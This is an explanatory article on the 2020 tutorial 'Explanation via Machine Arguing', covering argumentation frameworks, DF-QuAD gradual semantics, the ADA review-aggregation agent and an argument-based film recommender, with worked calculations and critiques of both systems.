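# "Explanation via Machine Arguing": the 2020 tutorial by Cocarascu, Rago and Toni on explaining AI through argumentation

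## What is machine arguing, and what does the chapter set out to show?

"Explanation via Machine Arguing" is a set of lecture notes on explainable AI, research that tries to give people usable reasons for an AI system's outputs. Oana Cocarascu, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni, then all at Imperial College London, wrote it in 2020. They propose representing the basis for an output as a graph of points for and against it, and answering users' questions with reasons drawn from that graph. They illustrate this with two systems, one that scores films from critics' reviews and one that recommends films.

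The notes come from the Reasoning Web Summer School, a yearly course on automated reasoning. Jung (2020), in *Call for Applications*, invited students and researchers to the sixteenth edition on 24–26 June, which had moved online because of COVID-19. Manna and Pieris (2020) published eight of the lectures that October in *Reasoning Web. Declarative Artificial Intelligence*. The publisher's description still places the school in Oslo, but Rago's own list, *Events, Awards and Activities*, records the tutorial as virtual. The school's lecture page, *rw lectures*, lists Toni as a professor of computational logic and Cocarascu and Rago as researchers with recent doctorates, Cocarascu's on generating argument graphs from data and Rago's on scoring arguments by degree. The abstract on that page listed three kinds of argumentative explanation and a comprehensive review of the literature. The printed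 chapter is narrower, covering two kinds with one main example of each.

Cocarascu, Rago and Toni argue that explanation methods have mostly been developed for single AI systems or narrow settings. A designer has to decide whether to explain the whole model or one result, whether the reader is an expert, which medium suits the information, and how the reader may respond. Answering these questions separately for each system produces ad hoc methods with little in common. They also had in mind products such as Microsoft's Cortana, a personal assistant that cannot hold an explanatory conversation unless an underlying system supplies the explanations. Toni and Rago (2020) presented the same criticism at a knowledge-representation conference that September, under the new title *Argumentative Explanations in AI*.

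The phrase "machine arguing" is older than the chapter. On a home page last updated in 2024, Toni lists it as a research focus and refers readers to a 2016 inaugural lecture for a summary. Imperial College London advertised that lecture with the idea that people will value advice from machines only if the machines can argue. Toni then used the phrase in the title of a talk in Warsaw in September 2018 at COMMA, a conference on computational models of argument. dblp's *COMMA 2018* gives the full title as "Machine Arguing: From Data and Rules to Argumentation Frameworks". Toni's slides, *From data and rules to argumentation frameworks*, summarise the programme as a chain that runs from some AI, through some argumentation framework and some way of evaluating it, to some task done "explainably". Toni ends the slides by asking whether machine arguing is the future for explainable AI, which the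 2020 chapter no longer presents as a question.

### From a system to a graph to an explanation

Cocarascu, Rago and Toni use "machine arguing" for the process in which a designer extracts an argumentation framework from an AI system, or from the data that will feed one, and then uses the framework to produce explanations that the user can question. An argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges record which arguments count for or against others.

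Suppose a recommender has picked a film, and the extracted graph has the director as a point in favour and the genre as a point against. The system can cite the director when a user asks why the film was recommended, and the genre when a user asks why it did not score higher. It can also use the same graph to produce a chart or a table. "Explanation via Machine Arguing" responds to the complaint about ad hoc methods by extracting the graph once and using it for as many forms of explanation as the audience needs.

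How far that answer holds depends on how the graphs are extracted. Cocarascu, Rago and Toni write that the method can in principle start from any AI system, but concede that extraction has to follow principles suited to the system's components and that the explanations need engineering. A sceptic could say that the ad hoc work has only moved from writing explanations to building graphs. The chapter can use its two examples to show that very different systems can produce similar graphs, and that similar graphs support similar conversations.

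A designer can produce the graph in two ways. The first is to build a system on arguments from the start, as Cocarascu, Rago and Toni do with film reviews. The designer chooses a *semantics*, which is a rule for evaluating the arguments in a framework, and the system's score is whatever the graph yields under that rule. The second is to extract arguments from a system that contains none, such as an existing recommender. The designer then has less freedom, because the recommender has already computed its predicted ratings and the strengths in the graph must match them. The edges must also make sense of those ratings as a debate, so if a film lowered a predicted rating, its edge has to be an attack.

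A system built on arguments computes its score from the same graph that provides the explanation, so the two cannot conflict, but the score itself may be poor. An extracted framework does not affect the score, and the risk is that its graph does not accurately describe the computation.

### Why arguments?

Cocarascu, Rago and Toni chose computational argumentation, which represents debates as graphs and works out which positions are defensible, partly because the field was decades old by 2020 and researchers had already used it to support explanation. The reason they emphasize most is that people already argue. Lawyers and politicians do it for a living, doctors weigh evidence for and against treatments, and everyone else argues to explain things and exchange information. "Explanation via Machine Arguing" adds that argument suits the human wish to treat machines as if they were people. That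 wish also creates a risk, since users may trust a system more than its underlying graph justifies if it seems to reason with them.

The appeal to human habit goes back to the start of the field. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) set out to study the basic mechanism people use when they argue and to implement it on a computer. A retrospective published 25 years later under the same title offers children as evidence, since they argue with their parents without being taught how and keep asking "Why?".

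This is fair evidence that arguing comes naturally. It is less clear whether the chapter's graphs do, because their nodes are often not arguments in the everyday sense. A node can be an actor or a genre, for example. Cocarascu, Rago and Toni openly treat arguments as abstract entities, which count as arguments because relations of attack or support connect them.

In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken objects to the growing practice in applied work of treating plain statements as arguments. For Prakken, a genuine argument has premises, a conclusion and an inference between them. In one example, "SUVs are very safe, safety is very important to us" supports "We should buy an SUV". Most people would call this one argument, but the graph splits it into two nodes and an edge. Rules that make sense for statements may then fail for genuine arguments.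 Prakken credits Rago and co-authors with saying plainly what their nodes stand for, so the objection is weaker against the chapter's arithmetic than against its claim to mirror human debate.

### Accepted sets and degrees of strength

Dung's frameworks contain only attacks. Each is a pair ⟨X, L⁻⟩, where X is a set of arguments and L⁻ is a set of ordered pairs (b, a), meaning that b attacks a. A *bipolar* framework ⟨X, L⁻, L⁺⟩ adds a second set of pairs for support. In the 2018 slides, Toni took three statements from two hotel reviews: the reviewer recommends the hotel, it has nice rooms, and the room was very dusty. A bipolar graph can represent both the dust as an attack on the recommendation and the nice rooms as support for it, while an attack-only graph can represent only the attack.

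A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, or QBAF, is a quadruple ⟨X, L⁻, L⁺, τ⟩ made up of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a function τ. This function gives each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. The definition comes from earlier work on the properties such frameworks should have, including *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation* by Baroni, Rago and Toni. The recommender uses a tripolar framework, which adds a third relation, neutralisation.

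Researchers evaluate these graphs in two broad ways. The older way picks out sets of arguments, called *extensions*, that a reasonable person could accept together. The most cautious is the grounded extension. It starts with every argument that nothing attacks. Every argument that the accepted ones defend, meaning that they attack each of its attackers, is then added, and this step repeats until nothing changes.

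The chapter has a small example with five arguments, in which β and δ attack α, and γ attacks ε. Nothing attacks β, γ or δ, so the grounded extension is {β, γ, δ}. It excludes α and ε because no argument defends them by attacking their attackers.

Every attack-only framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* illustrates this with a debate on vegetarianism. Argument A is that the diet is advisable because it is healthier, and B is that it is inadvisable because it can promote specific health problems. C is that animals have rights because they are sentient, and D is that they have none because they lack moral judgement. A and B attack each other, as do C and D, and C also attacks B. Every argument has an attacker, so the procedure has no starting point and the grounded extension is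 empty. Less cautious definitions of an extension give three alternative sets: A with C, A with D, and B with D.

That kind of verdict is too coarse for scoring films. The chapter relies throughout on *gradual semantics*, which assign each argument a number, called its dialectical strength, after taking its attackers and supporters into account. Prakken reserves "dialectical" for how well a position stands up in a live discussion, where people can bring in new arguments, and distinguishes this from rhetorical strength, the power to persuade. A number computed from a fixed graph measures neither, so a high strength does not guarantee that a user will find the explanation convincing.

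### The DF-QuAD formulas

The chapter's gradual semantics is DF-QuAD (Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which fixes a discontinuity in an earlier method, QuAD. *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with engineers choosing how to control a dining room's ventilation. With only points in its favour, the option "user control" scored 0.950. Adding the objection that negligent users can cause losses lowered the score to 0.675 under QuAD and to 0.850 under DF-QuAD.

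Their figures imply a base score of 0.5, points in favour worth 0.9 together, and an objection worth only 0.2. QuAD calculated one score from the points in favour (0.95) and another from the objection (0.4), then averaged them. The discontinuity arises because QuAD averaged the scores whenever there was an objection, however weak. As the objection's strength approaches zero, its separate score rises towards 0.5 and the average approaches 0.725, but removing the objection makes the score jump back to 0.95. Rago and colleagues thought such a large drop disproportionate in engineering design, though perhaps not in online democracy.

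DF-QuAD works in two stages. It first combines the strengths of all the attackers of an argument into one number, vₐ, and the strengths of all its supporters into another, vₛ. An empty group counts as 0 and a single member keeps its own strength. Two strengths x and y combine by the probabilistic sum:

f(x, y) = x + y − xy

The same formula then combines the result with the strength of a third member, and so on; the order doesn't affect the final result. This is also the formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Two attackers of strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.75, and the total can't exceed 1 however many attackers there are.

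The second stage sets the two totals against the base score v₀ by means of a combination function c:

c(v₀, vₐ, vₛ) = v₀ − v₀ · |vₛ − vₐ|, if vₐ ≥ vₛ

c(v₀, vₐ, vₛ) = v₀ + (1 − v₀) · |vₛ − vₐ|, if vₐ < vₛ

The strength σ(a) of an argument a is c(τ(a), vₐ, vₛ), where τ(a) is its base score and vₐ and vₛ are the combined strengths of its attackers and supporters. If vₐ is larger, the base score is reduced by a fraction vₐ − vₛ of its value. If vₛ is larger, the base score is increased by a fraction vₛ − vₐ of the distance between it and 1. If the two are equal, the strength equals the base score.

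If every argument in the attack-only example has a base score of 1, the strengths of β, γ and δ stay at 1, while those of α and ε fall to 0. Rago and colleagues report that this match with the grounded extension holds generally, with arguments in the extension at 1 and the others at 0.

Since each strength depends on others, the calculation starts with arguments that have no incoming edges and works forward. A graph with loops may have no such arguments. In that case, Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, treat the strengths as solutions to simultaneous equations. They sketch why a solution exists and conjecture that it is unique. They also prove that when the base score is 0.5, both cases of the combination function reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 · (vₛ − vₐ).

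### The chapter's example, completed

Cocarascu, Rago and Toni illustrate the formulas on a bipolar version of the five-argument graph, with every base score set to 0.5. It keeps the earlier attacks, from β and δ on α and from γ on ε, and adds supports from γ to α and from ε to δ. They compute only the strengths of γ and ε, but the other three can be calculated in a few lines.

| Argument | Attack total vₐ | Support total vₛ | Strength |
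|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| γ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ε | 0.5 (from γ) | 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 |
| δ | 0 | 0.25 (from ε) | 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.625 |
| α | 0.8125 (from β and δ) | 0.5 (from γ) | 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.3125 = 0.34375 |

Only α needs the probabilistic sum. Its attackers have strengths 0.5 and 0.625, which combine to 0.5 + 0.625 − 0.5 · 0.625 = 0.8125. This exceeds its one supporter's strength of 0.5 by 0.3125, so α loses that fraction of its base score and ends at 0.34375. The shortcut 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.5 − 0.8125) gives the same result.

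In the attack-only graph, α was out. Here it has a low but nonzero strength because γ helps it in two ways. γ supports α directly, and it also weakens ε, which leaves less support for δ, one of α's attackers. Without γ, ε returns to 0.5, δ rises to 0.75, and α drops to 0.0625. A user who asked what was raising α's strength could therefore be told that it was γ, and by how much. Cocarascu, Rago and Toni want a framework to make this kind of exchange possible.

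The number depends on the choice of semantics. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) propose rival semantics in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* and find two faults in DF-QuAD. If an argument has no supporters, a single attacker of strength 1 reduces the argument's strength to 0, whatever its base score. If it has both an attacker and a supporter of strength 1, the totals for the two sides cancel, so that one supporter can offset any number of attackers. Both faults follow from the probabilistic sum, which further arguments cannot increase once it reaches 1.

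They also scored one small debate about AI and employment under several methods. The central claim had a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final score was 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under a method called quadratic energy and 0.41 under an Euler-based one. All three scores are below the base score, but by quite different amounts, and the designer of an argument-based system has to choose a method. DF-QuAD is still commonly used. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), for example, uses it alongside quadratic energy for decisions by large language models.

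## How are film reviews turned into a score that can explain itself?

Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews, scores a film by the percentage of critics who liked it. A film at 60% or above is "Fresh" and anything lower is "Rotten". Each review counts as either for or against, so a critic who mildly enjoyed a film adds as much to its score as one who loved it. A film could reach 100% on mildly positive reviews alone. The percentage also doesn't show the critics' reasons, and a viewer may not care about what the critics disliked.

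Cocarascu, Rago and Toni (2019) proposed the alternative that became the chapter's first main example in *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents*. Their argumentative dialogical agent, ADA, converts reviews into votes on a film and its features, then builds a QBAF from the votes. The film's score is its dialectical strength in that graph, and users can ask ADA for the reasons behind the score.

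### From sentences to votes

ADA first needs a list of things that critics might judge. For Woody Allen's *Wonder Wheel*, these are acting, directing, writing and themes. Kate Winslet and Justin Timberlake are sub-features of acting, and "amusement park" is a sub-feature of themes. Each sub-feature has exactly one parent, so they form a tree with the film at the top. The actors' names come from the film's metadata, while "amusement park" comes from the reviews, several of which mention Coney Island or a fairground. Allen is the only director, so one node represents both him and the directing.

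ADA splits each review into sentences, then divides sentences that contain words such as "but", "although", "however" or "despite", which often mark a change of opinion. One critic wrote that despite a stunning performance by Winslet and beautiful cinematography, *Wonder Wheel* soon lost its charm. ADA separates the praise from the complaint, and a sentiment classifier scores each phrase between −1 and 1, giving the praise 0.833 and the complaint −0.604.

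ADA treats phrases that score between −0.6 and 0.6 as neutral and ignores them. It turns the others into positive or negative votes, using names and a short glossary to decide what each vote is about. "Cast" and "performance", for example, refer to acting. This critic votes for Winslet and against the film. The cinematography gets no vote because it isn't on the list of features. If a critic both praises and criticises the same feature, ADA bases the vote on the phrase with the strongest sentiment.

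A sub-feature takes precedence over anything more general in the same phrase. A second critic compared *Wonder Wheel* to the fairground ride in its title and called it entertaining, in a phrase that scored 0.741. ADA therefore records a vote for the amusement-park theme, although the critic was praising the film.

Review snippets are short and leave many votes missing, so ADA fills some of the gaps by *augmentation*. If a critic has voted on a sub-feature but not on its parent, ADA adds a matching vote on the parent. For the critic who praised Winslet, it therefore adds a vote for acting. A vote on acting, even an added one, can also fill a missing vote on the film, and so can a vote on a sole director or writer. Votes on themes can't, because the program can't find themes for some films. Augmentation doesn't overwrite existing votes, so this critic's vote against the film doesn't change.

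### From votes to a graph

The votes determine each argument's base score. If V⁺ and V⁻ are the numbers of votes for and against an argument, and |C| is the number of critics, the formulas are:

τ(film) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (V⁺ − V⁻) / |C|

τ(feature) = |V⁺ − V⁻| / |C|

A film's base score is 1 if every critic votes for it and 0 if every critic votes against it. The formula in effect counts each silent critic as half a vote in favour. A feature's base score measures only how far opinion leans, and the edges of the graph show which way.

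A feature supports the film if it has more votes for than against, and attacks it if it has more against. A sub-feature supports its parent feature if their majorities agree, and attacks it if they differ. For example, if critics disliked both a film's acting and one of its actors, the actor supports the acting node. That node stands for the claim that the acting was poor, so the actor's support strengthens the node's attack on the film.

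The following case is invented, with ten critics:

| Argument | Votes for | Votes against | Base score | Edge | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | supports acting | 0.4 |
| Acting | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | supports the film | 0.64 |
| Directing | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | attacks the film | 0.3 |
| Film | 6 | 2 | 0.7 | none | 0.802 |

Under DF-QuAD, the actor's score raises the acting score to 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.64. The acting score then exceeds the directing score by 0.34, which raises the film's score to 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.34 = 0.802.

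### Ties, repeated votes and lost shades of opinion

Under the chapter's formal definition, a feature with equal votes for and against supports its parent, but in the *Wonder Wheel* example the tied features, Timberlake and the writing, are neutral and have no edge. Adding the edges would not change the parent's strength. A tie gives each feature a base score of 0, and neither has sub-features to raise it, so their strengths stay at 0 and they have nothing to add.

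A tied vote on a feature affects the film's score when the feature has sub-features. Under the definition, every sub-feature of a tied feature supports it, including those that critics disliked, and the tied feature supports the film. Suppose the votes on acting in the invented case were tied at 3 to 3, and the actor had four votes against and none for. The unpopular actor's strength of 0.4 would pass through acting to the film as support, raising the film's score to 0.73 from the 0.49 it would have without edges for ties.

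Oksanen (2020), in *ADA-X*, an undergraduate thesis that Toni supervised at Imperial, avoids this by giving tied features no edges.

Augmentation lets a single remark count at three levels, though no critic gets two votes on the same node. Suppose one of the four critics who liked the invented film's actor wrote about nothing else. Augmentation also gives that critic votes for the acting and the film, and all three votes contribute to the film's strength. Without the remark, the film would score about 0.724 instead of 0.802. With the remark but without augmentation, it would score 0.748, so about two-thirds of the remark's effect comes from augmentation.

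Some of this is reasonable, since a critic who praises only the star probably liked the acting. Assuming that the critic also liked the film is a bigger step. Oksanen's formal version of the rule uses only the original votes, so praise for an actor counts toward the acting but not toward the film.

Praise for parts of a film can also outweigh a poor verdict on the whole. The chapter quotes a third review of *Wonder Wheel*, which called Allen's work dull and offensive and produced a vote against the directing. Counting only the three quoted reviews, the film has two votes against it and none for it after augmentation, which gives it a base score of about 0.17. Acting and themes each support the film with a strength of 0.56, while directing attacks it with a strength of 0.33. The film's final score is about 0.56, above the midpoint, although two of the three critics disliked it. Three reviews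 are too few to test the method fairly, but averaging over more critics wouldn't remove this tendency.

The 0.6 threshold also discards information, because a phrase that scores 0.61 produces the same vote as one that scores 0.99. This repeats, at the level of phrases, the fault that Cocarascu, Rago and Toni found in Rotten Tomatoes. The effect can be seen in the chapter's exercise on *Inception*, whose solution lists seven potential votes from three critics. The last column here applies the threshold to them.

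| Critic | Remark | Polarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Leonardo DiCaprio acts with impressive control | 0.61 | vote for DiCaprio |
| First | Christopher Nolan gives the hero too thin an inner life | −0.5 | ignored |
| Second | Nolan's ideas disturb and dazzle | 0.8 | vote for directing |
| Second | The result is a knockout | 0.5 | ignored |
| Second | The film dreams big | 0.4 | ignored |
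| Third | The film at first left the critic cold | −0.7 | overridden by the next remark |
| Third | The critic can't stop thinking about the film | 0.8 | vote for the film |

After augmentation, all three critics have votes for the film, and its base score on these reviews is 1, the maximum. The first critic's complaint produces no vote, while their praise, only slightly stronger in sentiment, becomes a vote for DiCaprio, the acting and the film. With a threshold of 0.62, that critic would have no votes. In the exercise, the film's theme is "dream", but the only remark about dreaming in these reviews falls below the threshold.

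### Reading a conversation off the graph

The chapter's sample dialogue is about *The Post*. When a user asks why the film was highly rated, ADA finds its strongest supporter, the acting, and its strongest attacker, the writing, and answers that the acting was great, although the writing was poor. If the user asks about the acting, ADA moves down one level in the graph and credits Tom Hanks and particularly Meryl Streep. If the user asks about Streep, ADA quotes a line from a review, because the graph has nothing below her node.

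ADA produces the wording from templates. In *From formal argumentation to conversational systems*, Cocarascu, Rago and Toni present this as a general way to build systems that can discuss what a machine has computed. In Oksanen's version, "because" introduces the strongest supporter and "although" the strongest attacker. For the invented film, the answer would be that it was highly rated because the acting was good, although the directing was poor.

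Oksanen's printed template for a poorly rated product still puts the strongest supporter after "because", but describes it as poor. Supporters are the features that reviewers liked, so the explanation would attribute the low score to the best-liked feature. The attackers and supporters should swap places in that template.

Even when the wording is right, the answer leaves out much of the calculation. In the invented case, critics' votes on the film itself raise its score from a neutral 0.5 to 0.7, and the features add only another 0.102. Because the answer mentions only the features, a user could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the acting was the main reason for the score.

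A user who asks why *The Post* was highly rated may well mean the Rotten Tomatoes percentage, but in the dialogue ADA gives reasons for its own score. The two scores may also give different results on whether a film did well. In Oksanen's templates, a product is highly rated if its strength is above 0.5, while a film needs 60% on Rotten Tomatoes for a Fresh rating. If the scores matched closely, ADA's reasons would be a plausible account of the critics' views, but Rotten Tomatoes did not use those reasons to calculate its percentage.

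### How well the scores match

Cocarascu and colleagues tested ADA with several language-processing methods and gradual semantics, and describe the resulting strengths as "comparable" to the Rotten Tomatoes percentage. Oksanen reports that sentiment analysis was slightly better at finding votes than argument mining, which classifies one piece of text as attacking or supporting another. In *Generating argumentation frameworks from text*, Cocarascu (2019) had developed argument-mining models meant to work across different subjects and applied argument mining to Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

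The team also compared three semantics: DF-QuAD, its predecessor QuAD, and a restricted Euler-based semantics called REB. DF-QuAD came closest to the Rotten Tomatoes scores and REB was furthest away. REB had been expected to do better with large numbers of attackers or supporters, where DF-QuAD's totals level off. The invented film scores 0.802 under DF-QuAD, 0.722 under REB and 0.691 under QuAD. Only the QuAD result is below the film's base score of 0.7, so only under QuAD would the explanation be that the features count against the film overall.

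Rotten Tomatoes is an awkward standard for this test because Cocarascu and colleagues call its score arguably over-simplified. If ADA corrected the fault they identified, it should disagree with Rotten Tomatoes about films that many critics liked only mildly. A close match shows that the pipeline hasn't badly misread the reviews, but not that ADA's score is better or that its explanations are good. They mention no user tests in their abstract, and Oksanen's trial of a later version involved only three people.

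### From films to products

Applying ADA to Amazon reviews requires a different list of features for every kind of product. In *Automatic Product Ontology Extraction from Textual Reviews*, Oksanen, Cocarascu and Toni (2021) developed a way to learn these lists from the reviews. They started with hand-made trees of features for five products, which took less than two hours to build. They then took review sentences containing those features, hid the feature words, and trained two classifiers based on the language model BERT to rely on the surrounding text. People write about a camera's lens much as they write about a sweater's material, so the classifiers could also find features of products they hadn't been trained on.

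They tested the method on watches, televisions, necklaces, stand mixers and video games, none of which were among the original five. Three people checked the extracted relations, such as a screen being part of a television, and judged about 77% correct by majority vote. Relations from WordNet, a hand-compiled, dictionary-like database, were slightly more accurate at 81%, but it supplied only about six per product, compared with 24 for the new method.

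Sentiment analysis also had to change. Oksanen gives the example of a reviewer who had owned several terrible Sonicare toothbrushes but thought the new model was great. The original ADA gives a whole phrase one sentiment, so it would wrongly record a vote against the new model. The Amazon version estimates the sentiment towards each feature separately. In Oksanen's test on 100 Amazon reviews, the chosen model was correct about 79% of the time.

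Oksanen and colleagues then calculated strengths for the 20 most reviewed products in each of the five categories and compared them with Amazon's average star ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The average error was 10.8 points, or just over half a star, and ranged from 3.4 for televisions to 22.7 for stand mixers. Feature lists from three existing sources produced average errors between 19.6 and 25.0, although one of them did better on stand mixers and video games.

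These results support the new feature lists more clearly than they support the argument-based score. Oksanen and colleagues compared the feature lists with one another, but not with a simple baseline such as guessing the same rating for every product in a category. Popular products often have similar ratings, so such a guess might also come close. They left explanations of these scores to future work, although Oksanen's earlier thesis included a phone app that answered questions about Amazon products.

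## How are arguments extracted from a film recommender?

The chapter's second main example is a film recommender, and this time Cocarascu, Rago and Toni fit the graph to predictions the system has already made. They present the recommender as an existing AI system, but they had introduced it themselves in 2018, in *Argumentation-Based Recommendations*, as a recommender that could explain its recommendations. That makes it an easier case than a system someone else had built for accuracy alone.

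The chapter leaves out the arithmetic, which determines whether the graph describes the recommender correctly, and refers readers to the 2018 paper.

### How ratings spread

The recommender stores its data in an *aspect-item framework*, ⟨I, A, T, L, U, R⟩. I is the set of items, here films, and A is the set of aspects, such as Steven Spielberg or drama. Each aspect has one type from T: actor, director or genre. L links films to their aspects, U is the set of users, and R holds users' ratings of films and aspects. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so three stars out of five becomes 0. Most ratings are missing, and the recommender estimates them for one user at a time.

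Each user has a profile of weights between 0 and 1. The collaborative weight μ sets how much other people's ratings count, each type t has its own weight μₜ, and each other user v has a similarity ωᵥ.

The recommender first estimates what similar users think of a film, written ρ(film). It multiplies each of their ratings by that user's similarity, adds up the results and divides by the number of other users who rated the film.

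It then estimates the user's opinion of each aspect. If the user has rated the aspect, that rating stands. If not, the formula is:

P(aspect) = (own + μ · others) / (1 + μ)

Here "own" is the average of the user's ratings of films with that aspect, and "others" is the average of ρ over films with that aspect that the user hasn't rated. If the user has rated none of the films, "own" is 0. If similar users have given no ratings, the prediction is "own".

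Finally, the recommender averages the aspects of each type and combines the averages:

P(film) = (μ · ρ(film) + Σ μₜ · averageₜ) / (μ + Σ μₜ)

If no similar user has rated the film, the collaborative term disappears from the top and the bottom.

### *Catch Me If You Can*

In the 2018 example, a user has rated Leonardo DiCaprio 1, Spielberg 0.5, biography −0.5 and the film *Moulin Rouge* −1. The recommender has to predict the user's rating for *Catch Me If You Can*, a biographical drama directed by Spielberg and starring DiCaprio and Tom Hanks. One other user, whose similarity to the first is 0.5, has rated that film 0.5. *Moulin Rouge* is also a drama, and every weight is 1.

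| Source | Calculation | Rating | Edge to the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar user's opinion | 0.5 · 0.5 | 0.25 | none |
| DiCaprio | given | 1 | support |
| Hanks | (0 + 0.25) / 2 | 0.125 | support |
| Spielberg | given | 0.5 | support |
| Biography | given | −0.5 | attack |
| Drama | (−1 + 0.25) / 2 | −0.375 | attack |

The actors average 0.5625 and the genres −0.4375. The film's predicted rating is therefore (0.25 + 0.5625 − 0.4375 + 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.219, or roughly 3.4 stars.

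Rago and colleagues report 0.209. In the calculations for Hanks and drama, they divide by 1.5 instead of 2, apparently because they used the similarity of 0.5 where the formula calls for the collaborative weight of 1. This error barely changes the result.

### From ratings to attacks and supports

The graph's arguments are claims that the user likes a given film or aspect. An edge runs from a rating the recommender used to the rating it was used to estimate. For example, *Moulin Rouge* has an edge to drama, and drama has one to *Catch Me If You Can*. No edge leads to *Moulin Rouge* because the user has already rated it.

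An edge is an attack if the rating at its start is negative, a support if that rating is positive, and a neutralisation if it is zero. The result is a tripolar framework ⟨X, L⁻, L⁺, L⁰⟩, with one set of edges for each relation.

The graph can contain loops, as when *Catch Me If You Can* supports Hanks and Hanks supports the film. The calculation has no loop, because the film passes on the similar user's 0.25 rather than its own predicted rating.

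Neutralisation is needed because the recommender takes averages. Suppose a film has one actor with a rating of 1 and three with ratings of 0, and nothing else affects it. Its predicted rating is 0.25, whereas a film with only the first actor would get 1. The three neutral actors affect the prediction, so leaving out their edges would hide part of the calculation. Their edges can't be attacks, since a film with only those three actors would get 0, not a negative rating. Instead, they pull the prediction towards the midpoint of 0. If the user hated the first actor, the neutral actors would raise the film's rating from −1 to −0.25.

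Weak supporters lower an average in the same way. Hanks counts as a supporter of *Catch Me If You Can* because his rating is positive, and if it fell to 0, the film's predicted rating would drop from 0.219 to 0.203. But if he weren't in the film, the actors' average would be 1 and the predicted rating would rise to 0.328. The chapter defines a support as a positive effect on the predicted rating, which is true of Hanks only in comparison with a neutral actor. The graph therefore wrongly suggests that the film wouldn't have scored higher without him.

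The graph also has no edge for the similar user's direct effect on the film, although that user's opinion contributes 0.25 of the 0.875 that the recommender divides by 4.

Because of this omission, the graph can violate *weak balance*, a property that Rago and colleagues say it always has. Under weak balance, an argument with a single incoming edge must have a negative rating if the edge is an attack, a positive one if it is a support, and 0 if it is a neutralisation. Suppose genre is the only type, and a film has one genre, which the user rates 0.5. Suppose also that a fully similar user rates the film −1. With both weights at 1, the film's predicted rating is (−1 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.25, although its only incoming edge is a support.

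### One graph, several explanations

To explain a prediction, the method keeps only the arguments with a path to the film. For *Catch Me If You Can*, this removes the other aspects of *Moulin Rouge* but keeps *Moulin Rouge* itself, which affects the film through the drama genre. The explanation can then use all or part of this smaller graph.

The simplest explanation lists the supporters: the system recommended the film because the user likes DiCaprio, Spielberg and Hanks. A more balanced one gives the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, here the user's liking for DiCaprio and dislike of biographies. A third kind gives a chain of reasons. If the system had not recommended the film, it could explain that the film is a drama and that the user's rating of *Moulin Rouge* implied a dislike of dramas. "Explanation via Machine Arguing" also suggests mentioning neutralisers when the system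 is unsure, and comparing films to find combinations that matter, such as when a user likes Spielberg's films more if they star Hanks.

The same content can appear as a chart, a paragraph, a table or a conversation. In the chapter's chart, bars show the predicted ratings of the supporting and attacking aspects, coloured by type. The bars don't show how much each aspect contributes to the film's rating, although Cocarascu, Rago and Toni write that the chart makes this clear. DiCaprio's bar would be twice as long as Spielberg's, but both add the same amount to the film's rating because DiCaprio's rating is averaged with Hanks's.

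Their table has a similar problem. It gives each argument a relevance that decreases with distance from the film, so Hanks, one step away, appears more relevant than *Moulin Rouge*, two steps away, even though *Moulin Rouge* has four times as much effect in the worked example. Both displays would be more accurate if they showed how much each argument changed the prediction.

Rago and colleagues also suggest grouping aspects by type and naming the type with the largest positive effect. Their sample sentence attributes the recommendation mostly to the director. But the weights in their example are all equal, which makes the actors' average higher, so the sentence should name the actors.

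### Does feedback move ratings the right way?

Each format lets the user correct the system. A user can drag Spielberg's bar in the chart, change the stars in the table or choose a reply in a conversation. In one of the chapter's dialogues, a user liked *Catch Me If You Can* and asks why the system didn't recommend it. The system gives the genres, particularly drama, as the reason, and then *Moulin Rouge*. The user can accept this, ask for genres to count less, or give drama or *Moulin Rouge* a higher rating.

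In the example, correcting a rating moves the prediction in the direction the user wants. Raising the rating of *Moulin Rouge* from −1 to 0 lifts the predicted rating of *Catch Me If You Can* from 0.219 to 0.281. If the user thinks the prediction is too high, lowering Spielberg's rating from 0.5 to 0 reduces it to 0.094.

The effect of changing a type's weight is less predictable. In *Argumentation-Based Recommendations*, the slides for a workshop talk with the same title as the paper, Rago, Cocarascu and Toni (2018) give the example of a user who asks the system to consider actors less, and state without qualification that this reduces the film's predicted rating. In the paper, however, lowering the directors' weight is guaranteed to lower the rating provided that the users' similarities stay the same and the collaborative term is smaller than the weighted sum of the type averages.

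That condition isn't sufficient. The predicted rating is a weighted average, so reducing one type's weight lowers it only if that type's average is above the current prediction. Spielberg's 0.5 is above 0.219, so halving the directors' weight does lower *Catch Me If You Can*, to 0.179. The following invented film goes the other way:

| | Average | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
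| Directors | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Film's predicted rating | | 0.417 | 0.429 |

The collaborative term is 0 and the weighted type averages add up to 0.5, so the paper's condition holds. Directors make the largest positive contribution, so the system would name them as the main reason for the recommendation. A user who disliked the film and replied that directors don't matter would raise its rating.

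The same problem affects complaints that a rating is too low. If a film's genres average −0.3 and the film is rated −0.5, giving the genres less weight lowers the film's rating further, although the chapter suggests that this change may be guaranteed to raise the rating when the genres count against the film.

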